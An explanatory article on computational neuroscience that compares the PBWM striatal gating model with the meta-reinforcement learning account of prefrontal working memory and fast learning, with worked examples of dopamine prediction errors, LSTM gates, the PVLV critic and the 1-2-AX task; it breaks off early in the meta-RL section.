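# Meta-reinforcement learning and striatal gating as accounts of the prefrontal cortex

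## Working memory, dopamine and recurrent networks

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer, behind the forehead. People with damage there often have trouble holding a goal in mind or changing course when circumstances change. Holding a goal in mind involves working memory, which keeps information available for seconds or minutes after its source is gone so that it can guide behaviour. Changing course involves fast adaptation, the ability to learn within a few attempts which actions lead to reward in a new situation.

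A card game among friends requires both holding information in memory and learning from outcomes. A newcomer has to remember which suit the first player led, even after other cards have covered it, and has to infer from the wins and losses of a few hands that the player on the left bluffs. Someone who has played many other card games will probably infer this sooner than someone who has played none.

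Most explanations of this ability involve dopamine. A small population of midbrain neurons releases this chemical messenger, which changes the strength of connections between other neurons. The open question is what dopamine trains and where the fast learning happens. In the striatal gating account, dopamine trains the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, to operate gates, which are signals that control whether information enters, stays in or is read out of a memory. The main formal version is PBWM, the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory model of Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) puts forward the meta-reinforcement learning account, in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal network until it can remember and learn through its own activity. The two accounts share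 their anatomy, their learning signal and much of their mathematics.

### The loop through the striatum and thalamus

The prefrontal cortex sends axons to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain. The striatum projects to the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, which project to the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex. Different cortical regions feed different parts of the striatum. *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia* (van Beest, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) describes these streams as staying fairly separate throughout the loop.

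This loop is suitable for gating because of the sign of its connections. The output nuclei fire constantly, which inhibits the thalamus. When striatal neurons fire, they inhibit the output nuclei and so lift the inhibition on the thalamus. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* stresses that this disinhibition enables activity without directly causing it.

That is the direct pathway, whose striatal neurons mostly carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. It contains two inhibitory links, so its net effect is to excite the thalamus. Neurons with the D2 receptor start an indirect pathway, which has one more inhibitory link and so has the net effect of suppressing the thalamus. When van Beest and colleagues used light to activate direct-pathway neurons in five mice that were doing no task, activity rose in most of the cortical regions they imaged. Activating the indirect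 pathway in three idle mice produced no consistent change, although during behavioural tasks it lowered activity in the stimulated hemisphere. The opposition between the pathways therefore depends on what the animal is doing.

Anatomists described this circuit as a loop for decades before anyone showed that it was closed. Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, traced six parallel subnetworks and then tested whether the signal returns to the cells that sent it. They activated thalamic axons with light while recording from cortical neurons that project to the matching part of the striatum, and nine of 13 were excited. These recordings came from the mouth region of motor cortex, so they are indirect evidence about prefrontal cortex, but the tracing in *An open cortico-basal ganglia loop allows limbic control over motor output* also revealed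 a closed loop for the medial prefrontal cortex. The same study found that motor cortex also receives output from striatal regions it does not project to.

Prefrontal areas and the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus also form a shorter circuit, with connections in both directions. *Anatomical organization of forebrain circuits in the primate* reports that area 46 of the prefrontal cortex both projects to this nucleus and receives projections from it. Activity could therefore circulate between cortex and thalamus while the striatum acts on the thalamic end. Gating theorists treat the striatum as a switch on that circulation. Wang and colleagues instead treat the cortex, the connected basal ganglia and the thalamus as one recurrent network, in which activity feeds back so that past inputs affect later processing.

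### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards, without a teacher who supplies the right answer. Much of it runs on the reward prediction error: the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that had been expected. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives the standard temporal-difference form:

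$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step. $V(s)$ is the learner's current estimate of all the reward to come from state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error $\delta_t$: $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\delta_t$.

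Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives one step later, and the trial then ends. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, $\alpha$ be 0.5, and every estimate start at 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the light produces none, so the estimate for the juice step rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to juice produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before any juice has arrived, and the light starts to gain value. With enough trials, the estimates settle at 1 for the juice step and 0.9 for the light, while the estimate for the waiting period before the light stays near 0 because nothing in that period predicts when the light will come.

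| Moment | Error on first trial | Error after learning | Error after learning, if no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Light gives way to juice step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice falls due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons behave much like this table. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the 1997 work of Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in which between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Theorists call these brief changes phasic dopamine, to distinguish them from the slower background level.

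The better evidence that the dopamine signal drives learning comes from blocking, since the signal's resemblance to a prediction error would not show this on its own. In blocking, a rat that already expects food after one cue learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is fully predicted and there is no error. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in that situation, the rats did learn about the second cue.

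Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied how the brain performs the subtraction in the temporal-difference formula in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They first gave mice an odour followed by direct stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower (ventral) striatum, in place of a natural reward. Dopamine release gradually came to rise after the odour and dip when the stimulation was omitted, though both changes were small, around 5 percent of the response to unexpected water. They then stimulated striatal D1 neurons in untrained mice with pulses and ramps of various shapes. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, close to what the formula gives if D1 activity stands for $V$. So the striatum, one place where dopamine changes connections, also seems to supply the value estimates from which dopamine neurons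 compute their error.

Dudhabhate and Costa describe three exceptions to the theory. Dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and in some experiments dopamine supports learning with no reward present. Modified versions of the formula can explain some of these findings. Learning without reward is harder to explain, and they think the field is probably moving toward a substantially improved theory or a different one. Both accounts of the prefrontal cortex rely on the simple version, in which dopamine carries a single number. If dopamine carries richer errors, either a striatal gate or a prefrontal network could learn more from it than a single number allows.

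### Actor and critic

An estimate of future reward does not yet settle what to do. In an actor-critic system one component, the actor, holds the policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another component, the critic, holds the value estimates $V(s)$. A single prediction error trains both. The critic updates its estimate as above, and the actor adjusts its parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

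$$\delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The action just taken becomes more likely in that state if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at some choice, the actor goes left, and a reward of 1 ends the trial. The error is +0.5, so going left becomes more likely and the critic's estimate rises. If the critic had predicted 1, the error would have been zero and neither the actor nor the critic would have changed.

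Subtracting the critic's estimate makes learning less noisy. If every option gave a reward between 10 and 11, learning from raw reward would make every action the agent tried much more likely, and the better actions would differ only in getting a slightly larger increase. Jensen notes that subtracting such a baseline can reduce the variance of learning without changing its average direction.

Neuroscientists commonly place the actor in the dorsal (upper) striatum and the critic in the ventral striatum. Actions in this scheme need not be movements, so an actor could also learn when to store something in memory. The gating account depends on this possibility.

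### Storing the past in weights or in activity

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit's activity depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of the connections between them. Such a network can retain information about the past in two ways. Learning can change the weights, roughly as it changes synapses in a brain, and the change lasts until further learning alters it. If the connections form loops, activity can also keep circulating, which lets the network's activations preserve information about past events, as Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*.

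A single unit that feeds back to itself shows how storage in weights and storage in activity interact. Its activity is $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input and $w$ is the weight on the feedback connection. If the input is 1 on a single step and 0 afterwards, about a thousandth of the signal is left after ten steps when $w$ is 0.5, about a third when $w$ is 0.9, and all of it when $w$ is 1. In each case the weight stays fixed and the memory of the input is entirely in the activity, but the weight determines how long that memory lasts. Slow learning that adjusts $w$ can therefore improve a memory that operates on a much faster timescale.

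Brains plausibly use both sustained neural activity and synaptic plasticity. Van Beest and colleagues note that neurons in several regions stay active during the delay of a memory task in ways that reflect the stimulus the animal saw earlier. Dopamine influences plasticity at the synapses from cortex to striatum.

### Why hidden facts make memory necessary

Reinforcement learning theory usually starts from the Markov assumption, under which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can see the whole state, it needs no memory to act well. But many tasks contain a latent state, a fact that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer, such as whether an opponent is bluffing.

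In a simple example, a screen shows one target on the left and one on the right. Choosing one target is rewarded 80 percent of the time and choosing the other 20 percent, and the two occasionally swap roles without any visible sign. Because the screen always looks the same, a policy that depends only on the screen must choose left with a fixed probability. Each side is the better one half the time, so the policy receives an average reward of 0.5 per choice whatever that probability is.

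Remembering only the last choice and its outcome helps. If left was rewarded, left is the better side with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8; if it was not, right is the better side with the same probability. Choosing the side more likely to be better yields 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 rewards per choice, ignoring the occasional swap. Remembering three outcomes raises this to about 0.74. An agent that always knew which side was better would average 0.8.

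So a good policy here has to depend on history. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) define the policy as a function of all the observations, actions and rewards since the episode began. They trained recurrent networks on two-option tasks of this general kind, with fixed odds within each episode, and then froze the weights, so the networks could store what they learned about a new task only in their activity. Without the last reward as an input, performance fell to chance.

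The agent does not need to store every past trial. In the two-target task, it only needs to track the probability that left is currently better. The argument also does not establish where the agent stores that probability. A learner with no working memory could adjust its weights after each trial, raising or lowering its estimate for the side it chose, and its behaviour would also depend on history. However, the simplest such learner would treat the sides separately. If it found that left was no longer rewarded, it would not change its estimate for right until it tried right again.

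In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues that Wang and colleagues discuss, one of two targets gave monkeys juice and the other did not, and the roles reversed intermittently. Once a monkey had experienced the change at one target, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other. The prediction error evidently depends on inferring the hidden arrangement of rewards, which the simplest learner does not do.

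### The LSTM unit

The self-connected unit above has an awkward limitation. A fixed feedback weight gives every input the same lifetime, whereas a card player needs to keep the suit that was led until the trick ends and then drop it at once. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network design that deals with this by letting the network control its own storage from moment to moment. In the form that *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) treats as standard, its equations are:

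$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The input at step $t$ is $x_t$, the stored content (the "cell") is $c_t$, and $h_t$ is the output the units pass to one another and to the rest of the system. The matrices $U$ and $W$ and the biases $b$ are the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry.

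Each gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains their roles. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content, the tanh term in the fourth equation, enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content remains. Its name is misleading, since a value near 1 keeps the content, and Wang and colleagues call it the maintenance gate. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much the stored content influences the output at the current step, so a unit can hold information without affecting the output until that information is useful. For the card player, the input gate would open when the first card is played, the forget gate would stay near 1 while the others play, and the output gate would open when the player's turn comes.

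These gates are graded, and small differences in their values compound over time. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves about 37 percent of the content after 100 steps, while one that stays at 0.9 preserves almost none. Gate values are part of the network's activity and change at every step with the input and the previous output, while the weights that compute them can stay fixed. In some versions, such as the one in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), the gates also receive the cell's content directly.

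Wang and colleagues built their model of the prefrontal network from LSTM units. Each unit has its own gates, and reward-driven training sets the gate weights along with all the others. PBWM also uses gates to control what a memory takes in and keeps, but the striatum operates them from outside the memory.

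## The striatal gating account

Any memory that consists of neural activity involves a tradeoff between updating quickly and staying stable. If new input can easily change the activity, the memory takes in information quickly, but the next distraction can overwrite it. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly argue in *Banishing the Homunculus* that the brain therefore needs a gate to switch between updating the memory and protecting it.

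One gate for the whole prefrontal cortex would not be enough. A card player has to remember the trump suit for an entire hand while replacing the led suit at every trick, and if storing the new suit opened the gate everywhere, it could overwrite the trump suit. Some early models did use dopamine as a global gate that briefly made prefrontal activity easier to change. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, object that such a gate would probably affect everything at once, because dopamine fibres spread widely through the prefrontal cortex and dopamine neurons fire in similar ways. The striatum is a better candidate because each of its parallel loops with the frontal cortex could control a separate part of memory.

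This idea came from research on movement, where a common view is that the frontal cortex prepares possible actions and the basal ganglia release one of them in the right context. *Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory* (Frank, Loughry and O'Reilly, 2001) compared this to releasing the brakes and proposed that the same kind of circuit releases updates to memory. PBWM, the model in *Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006), added a way for the circuit to learn from reward which updates to release.

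The word "homunculus" in Hazy and colleagues' title refers to an inner person whose intelligence a theory relies on but does not explain. Many theories of working memory include a "central executive" that chooses what to remember, without explaining how it chooses. In PBWM, the choice comes from striatal neurons whose connections were shaped by past rewards. Much of the model's appeal is that it replaces the executive with a learned mechanism, using a circuit the brain already needs for movement. The model also has an unusual range, with versions that have reproduced behaviour in the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a conflicting colour word), task switching, and the N-back task (reporting whether a stimulus matches the one n steps earlier).

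### From Go neurons to a stored item

PBWM divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, small clusters of interconnected neurons that are fairly isolated from their neighbours. The human prefrontal cortex may contain as many as 20,000 of them, by an estimate that Hazy and colleagues take from the 2001 paper. Each stripe in the model has its own loop through the striatum and thalamus, and an update to one stripe works as follows:

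1. A stimulus activates sensory areas of the cortex. The striatum receives this activity, along with activity from the prefrontal cortex that reflects what is already in memory.
2. If updating a particular stripe has led to reward in similar situations, that stripe's "Go" neurons fire. These belong to the direct pathway.
3. The Go neurons inhibit the substantia nigra pars reticulata, one of the output nuclei that otherwise keep the thalamus inhibited.
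4. With the inhibition gone, excitation can flow between the thalamus and the stripe.
5. This excitation toggles a switch in the stripe's neurons, which then hold the new pattern after the stimulus has disappeared.

The switch in the last step depends on bistability. The neurons have two stable states, and internal currents help them keep firing in only one of them. The neurons also excite one another, which helps to sustain the pattern. The striatum influences only when and in which stripe an update happens, and the content of the update comes from the cortex.

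"NoGo" neurons, which belong to the indirect pathway, oppose the Go neurons by inhibiting the external segment of the globus pallidus, which is itself inhibitory. If NoGo activity outweighs Go activity in a stripe's loop, the gate stays closed and the stripe keeps the information it was holding. The subthalamic nucleus adds background inhibition by exciting the substantia nigra.

The bistable switch has some direct support. In their review of working memory models, Hazy and colleagues describe an experiment in which M. Wang and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors, which can drive a lasting current once a neuron is active, in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. This stopped the persistent activity and impaired the monkeys' spatial memory, whereas blocking the faster-acting AMPA receptors did not stop the activity. The experiment is good evidence about how prefrontal neurons maintain a memory,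 but it does not show that the striatum operates the switch. Hazy and colleagues also leave open whether a gate opens only briefly at the start of a memory, as PBWM assumes, or has to stay open for as long as the memory lasts.

### The 1-2-AX task

The gating theorists' standard test requires selective updating. A participant sees digits and letters one at a time. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed immediately by an X. If the last digit was a 2, the target is a B followed immediately by a Y. The participant presses the right key when the second letter of a target appears and the left key after every other character. Other characters, such as C or 3, are distractors.

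Suppose the sequence is 1, C, A, X, B, X, 2, B, Y, and a trained network uses one stripe for digits and another for letters.

| Stimulus | Digit stripe | Letter stripe | Key | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go: stores 1 | NoGo: stays empty | Left | The target is now A–X |
| C | NoGo: keeps 1 | NoGo: stays empty | Left | C is a distractor |
| A | NoGo: keeps 1 | Go: stores A | Left | A could begin a target |
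| X | NoGo: keeps 1 | NoGo: keeps A | Right | The A–X target is complete |
| B | NoGo: keeps 1 | Go: replaces A with B | Left | The old A no longer counts |
| X | NoGo: keeps 1 | NoGo: keeps B | Left | B–X is not a target |
| 2 | Go: replaces 1 with 2 | NoGo: keeps B | Left | The target is now B–Y |
| B | NoGo: keeps 2 | Go: stores B again | Left | B could begin a target |
| Y | NoGo: keeps 2 | NoGo: keeps B | Right | The B–Y target is complete |

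When the A arrives, the letter stripe has to open while the digit stripe stays closed. A global gate would either lose the 1 or miss the A. The letter stripe also has to open for the first B, even though B isn't part of the target while the 1 is stored. Otherwise the stripe would still hold A, and the X that follows would look like the end of a target. The network also needs a way to clear old letters, because the stripe still contains A after the first X, and a second X immediately afterwards would wrongly produce a right keypress.

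The digit stripe must also influence processing elsewhere, because an A followed by an X requires the right key when the stored digit is 1 and the left key when it is 2. Hazy and colleagues call this influence top-down biasing and say it also acts on the gates. The striatum receives prefrontal activity, so the contents of one stripe can affect whether another stripe's gate opens.

A learner has to find the table's gating rules from feedback. With two stripes that can each open or stay closed at each of nine stimuli, there are 2^18 (262,144) possible gating patterns for this sequence alone. Storing the 1 also brings no benefit until the X arrives three stimuli later. The learner therefore faces two credit assignment problems. It has to work out which moment contributed to the outcome (temporal credit assignment) and which stripe did (structural credit assignment).

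### The PVLV critic

PBWM is an actor-critic system in which the actor's actions are gate openings. Its original critic is PVLV (primary value, learned value), which O'Reilly and his colleagues designed as an alternative to temporal-difference learning. Their main objection is that that method passes a reward prediction back one step at a time. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) point out in *PVLV* that this chain works best when the same events reliably occur in the same order. In a working memory task, however, an unpredictable number of distractors can come between a cue and the moment when it is needed.

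PVLV replaces the chain with two systems. The primary value system learns to expect rewards at the moment they occur. It has an excitatory part, $PV_e$, which is simply the reward $r$, and an inhibitory part, $PV_i$, which is the expected reward $\hat{r}$. The expectation is a weighted sum of the inputs $x_i$, and learning changes each weight $w_i$ in proportion to the error, at a learning rate $\varepsilon$:

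$$\delta_{pv} = PV_e - PV_i = r - \hat{r}, \qquad \Delta w_i = \varepsilon\,\delta_{pv}\,x_i$$

This rule can cancel the dopamine burst at an expected reward, but it cannot produce a burst at an earlier cue, because at that moment there is no reward to learn about. The learned value system supplies the earlier burst. Its excitatory part, $LV_e$, learns how much reward goes with each cue, and it learns only when a reward is present or expected:

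$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,(PV_e - LV_e)\,x_i & \text{if a reward is present or expected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The restriction matters because every cue comes on at a moment without reward. If the system learned at that moment too, it would learn that the cue is worthless. In the model, a reward counts as present or expected when $PV_e$ or $PV_i$ exceeds a threshold. The same condition determines which system controls dopamine:

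$$\delta = \begin{cases} PV_e - PV_i & \text{if a reward is present or expected} \\ LV_e - LV_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last term, $LV_i$, learns the same values as $LV_e$ but more slowly, and gradually cancels the burst at a familiar cue. Without it, a cue associated with reward would keep causing bursts indefinitely, and these would keep strengthening whatever action came with them. The model also needs a timing signal, so that $PV_i$ predicts the reward at the right moment, and a form of habituation, so that a cue causes a burst only at its onset.

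The earlier example of a light followed by juice shows how PVLV differs from temporal-difference learning. Suppose the light stays on until the juice comes, the learning rate is 0.5 in both methods, and $LV_i$ learns too slowly to have an effect yet.

| Trial | PVLV burst at light | Temporal-difference burst at light | Burst at juice, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
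| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

PVLV associates the light with the juice directly on the first trial. The simplest temporal-difference learner first has to give value to the step in between. With ten more steps between the light and the juice, the temporal-difference learner's first burst at the light would come on trial 13, while PVLV's would still come on trial 2. Temporal-difference learners can shorten this delay with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent inputs that lets one error update several earlier predictions. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that a trace helps but note that a long one makes the predictions less precise in time.

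PVLV requires the cue to still be active in the brain when the reward comes. If the light went off early, some part of the brain would have to keep a record of it. O'Reilly and colleagues cite evidence that animals need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn about a cue that ends before the reward, but not about one that lasts until the reward. PVLV predicts this difference, whereas a temporal-difference learner could in principle bridge the gap through any reliable sequence of states. O'Reilly and colleagues also cite experiments in which animals learned equally well from fixed and variable delays.

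The dopamine recordings were less decisive. The simplest temporal-difference models predict that the dopamine burst moves backwards in time from reward to cue during learning, and experimenters had not reliably seen this when O'Reilly and colleagues wrote in 2007. But O'Reilly's group did not treat its absence as strong evidence against the temporal-difference approach, because a model with a long eligibility trace need not predict the movement. More recent work is less favourable to PVLV. In its 2007 form, the ventral striatum only inhibits dopamine neurons, and the central nucleus of the amygdala excites them at a cue. Campbell and colleagues stimulated striatal D1 neurons and produced dopamine responses that fit the temporal-difference formula more directly. This is a problem for PVLV, but PVLV is only one proposed critic, and a gating model could keep its gates and use another.

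### Teaching the gates

In the first versions of PBWM, PVLV solved the problem of the delay between opening the gate and receiving the reward by treating the contents of memory as cues. Suppose an untrained network happens to store the 1, keeps it, and responds correctly to the A and X. The reward arrives while the digit stripe still holds the 1, so the learned value system comes to associate "1 in this stripe" with reward. The next time the network stores a 1, the stripe's new content causes a dopamine burst almost at once, which strengthens the connections that made the Go neurons fire.

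Dopamine has opposite effects on the two kinds of striatal neuron. A burst strengthens active connections onto Go neurons and weakens those onto NoGo neurons, and a dip does the reverse. A uniform dopamine signal is therefore risky in a network with many stripes. In the example sequence, the network responds correctly to the first X partly because NoGo neurons prevented the A from replacing the stored 1. A burst that reached every stripe equally could weaken those NoGo connections and make the network more likely to lose the 1 next time.

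PBWM's answer was to scale the dopamine signal by each stripe's own gating activity. If $g_j$ is the strength of the Go signal that gets through to the thalamus for stripe $j$, the stripe learns from

$$\delta_j = g_j\,\delta$$

Suppose a dopamine burst of size 1 occurs after the A is stored. If the letter stripe's gating activity was 0.9, that stripe receives a signal of 0.9. The digit stripe stayed closed, so it receives a signal near 0 and its connections hardly change. If a stripe opens and the outcome is worse than expected, that stripe receives most of the dip in dopamine, and its NoGo neurons become stronger.

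The scaling rule cannot distinguish a useful gate opening from a useless one that happened at the same time, so a stripe that regularly opens alongside a useful one gets reinforced as well. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter by O'Reilly, Frank and two colleagues, calls this "superstitious" gating. It adds that having several stripes speeds up learning, since the network can try different gating strategies in parallel and needs only one of them to work. However, Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit*, found that networks with more stripes than items to remember still did worse than networks that could merge similar items into one stripe. They attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit. So a brain with thousands of stripes could not learn by testing each one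 separately, and would need some prior restriction on which stripes to try.

### The correct answer as a second teacher

PBWM learns from the correct answer as well as from dopamine. After each response, the model compares its output with the correct one and adjusts connections in the cortical layers, which represent the stimuli and produce the response, to reduce the difference. A person who presses the wrong key in the 1-2-AX task may learn only that the response was wrong. Because there are only two keys, that is enough to work out the right one, so giving the model the correct answer provides little extra help. In a task with dozens of possible responses, the correct answer contains much more information than a reward does.

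This second teaching signal is relevant to the test that O'Reilly and Frank ran in 2006. They compared PBWM with three kinds of recurrent network that learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error in the output. One was the LSTM. Another used recurrent backpropagation, which traces errors back through the network's past activity. The third was the simple recurrent network, which receives a copy of its own activity from the previous step and has no gates.

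O'Reilly and Frank trained 20 networks of each type on the 1-2-AX task. They stopped training a network when it made no errors for two epochs in a row. Each epoch contained 25 digits, each followed by its letters. PBWM learned at about the same speed as the LSTM and recurrent backpropagation networks, while the simple recurrent networks took much longer. O'Reilly and Frank also reported that PBWM compared favourably with the standard methods on other working memory tasks.

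They concluded that a model built from known brain circuits could compete with methods that were not designed to be biologically realistic. They did not claim that PBWM was the fastest learner, since better settings might have improved the other networks. The result supports their conclusion and also shows that reward signals can train a set of gates, which had been reasonable to doubt. It gives no reason to think that the gates must lie outside the memory, because the LSTM, whose gates are part of the recurrent network, learned the same task about as well.

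### How later versions changed the model

The version in the LibreTexts chapter separates information that is available from information that is stored. The superficial layers of each stripe always reflect the current input. When Go activity sufficiently exceeds NoGo activity, the stripe's deep layers update to match the superficial ones and then keep firing. If the gate stays closed, the deep layers keep what they held before. A distractor can therefore pass through the superficial layers without disturbing the stripe's memory.

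This version also has separate gates for output. Some prefrontal neurons fire throughout a delay and others fire at the time of the response, and the chapter reports that a single neuron typically does not do both. The model therefore pairs each maintenance stripe with an output stripe. The maintenance stripe can hold information without affecting behaviour, and a second Go signal passes the information to the output stripe when it becomes useful. This division resembles that of the LSTM, which Hazy and colleagues name as an inspiration for such models.

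In Soni and Frank's simulations, an output gate selects which stored item influences the response. Their network receives several coloured bars in sequence, each at a different angle. It then receives a grey bar at one of those angles and must respond with the colour that went with it. When a coloured bar appears, its angle helps determine which stripe stores the colour. At the test, the same angle opens that stripe's output gate. If every stored colour influenced the response at once, the network could not produce the right one. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes gating in memory and in movement as the same set of operations, with dopamine reinforcing whichever gating actions lead to success. This makes the theory simpler, because the learning rule that selects a keypress can also select what to store and what to recall.

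The largest change concerns learning. In the early scheme, the amygdala had to detect which contents of the prefrontal stripes were useful, a process the model's developers came to regard as "much more complex and error-prone" than the one they now use. In the newer scheme, a striatal neuron that helps open a gate leaves a chemical tag on the connections that were active at the time. When a reward later produces a dopamine burst or dip, all the tagged connections change. In the 1-2-AX example, storing the 1 tags the connections that opened the digit stripe, and the reward at the first X strengthens them directly, so no part of the model has to identify the 1 as worth storing.

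LibreTexts cites evidence that such tags can last up to 90 minutes, far longer than any working memory trial. They can therefore connect a gate opening with its consequences, but they also give credit to useless openings along the way. The network needs many trials for this misplaced credit to average out. PVLV remains part of the project, and its software documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a much more detailed amygdala than the 2007 model had. However, the link between a stored item and its eventual reward now depends mainly on the tags.

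### Does each stripe get its own dopamine signal?

The scaling rule in the 2006 model assumes that a stripe whose gate has just opened learns from a stronger dopamine signal than its neighbours do. O'Reilly and Frank introduced the rule to solve structural credit assignment in the model, though nobody had recorded such signals. The assumption also fits poorly with Hazy and colleagues' argument against dopamine as a gate. They argue that dopamine neurons fire too uniformly to update one item and spare another, and it is hard to see how such a uniform signal could train a single gate.

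The tagging scheme is the best available defense of the model because it removes most of the need for the assumption. Every stripe could receive the same burst, and only the connections that had helped to open a gate would change. The NoGo connections that protected the 1 would not change, as long as keeping a gate closed left no tag. The model would then depend more on evidence about synapses than on evidence about dopamine neurons. The evidence for synaptic tagging is stronger, but it concerns tagging in general and not the gating of prefrontal stripes.

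Newer evidence also suggests that dopamine is less uniform than it once seemed. Hamid, Moore and PBWM co-creator Frank found that dopamine activity in mice moves across the dorsal striatum in waves (Carney Institute for Brain Science, 2021). The waves travelled from the middle of the striatum towards the side when a reward depended on what the mouse did, and in the opposite direction when it did not. Moore said that there had been hints that dopamine is not a "monolithic signaling molecule", but that no one had found a systematic pattern in its variation. The researchers proposed that the waves direct credit to the striatal region best suited to the task.

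Different parts of the striatum can therefore receive different dopamine signals from the same event, which counts against the strongest form of the objection. But the waves differ between broad regions, and a stripe is a small cluster of neurons. The waves also depended on whether the mouse controlled the reward, not on which item it had just stored. To test the 2006 assumption directly, experimenters would have to measure dopamine in striatal areas that serve neighbouring prefrontal clusters while an animal updates one memory and keeps another.

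## The meta-reinforcement learning account

PBWM has to assign credit to each gate separately, which is hard with a uniform dopamine signal. The meta-reinforcement learning account has no separate gates to train, because the prefrontal network comes to store and protect information as part of learning to earn reward.

In their 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose that the dopamine system, which learns from reward by changing synapses, creates a second learning system that works through prefrontal activity. Prefrontal neurons represent the values of options and the recent history of choices and rewards, which is most of what a reinforcement learner needs, so the brain seems to contain two complete systems for learning from reward. Some theorists had proposed that dopamine drives model-free learning, which strengthens whatever action preceded a reward, while the prefrontal cortex handles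 model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how a task works. But dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of the task, as in Bromberg-Martin's reversal experiment, which is hard to reconcile with this division.

### Three premises and an extra input

The account has three premises. The first is that the prefrontal cortex, with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, works as a recurrent network that outputs actions and estimates of value. The second is that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the network's connections, including those in the striatum, by model-free reinforcement learning. The third is that animals face a series of related tasks rather than a single repeated one.

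Earlier research supported each premise. Wang and Kurth-Nelson add the claim that the three together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm inside the network's activity. They call this effect meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. The slow learning across tasks is the outer loop, and the fast learning within a task is the inner loop.

The effect also depends on the network's inputs, which at each step are the current observation, its own previous action and the reward that followed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes only to the learning rule. Here it must also be an input, because a network with fixed weights has no other way to respond to whether its last choice was rewarded. This is why the networks in the 2016 paper performed at chance without it. Any signal that reliably accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest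 that the need for this information, and for circuits that can hold it long enough, may explain why meta-RL would arise in the loop through the dorsal prefrontal cortex and not in the loops that control movement.

### The outer loop

Most of the 2018 simulations used a network of 48 LSTM units, although the authors say that the effect needs only recurrence and no particular kind of gate. They trained it with advantage actor-critic, a version of the actor-critic method in which the error compares the critic's estimate with the rewards over several steps:

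$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}), \qquad \delta_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

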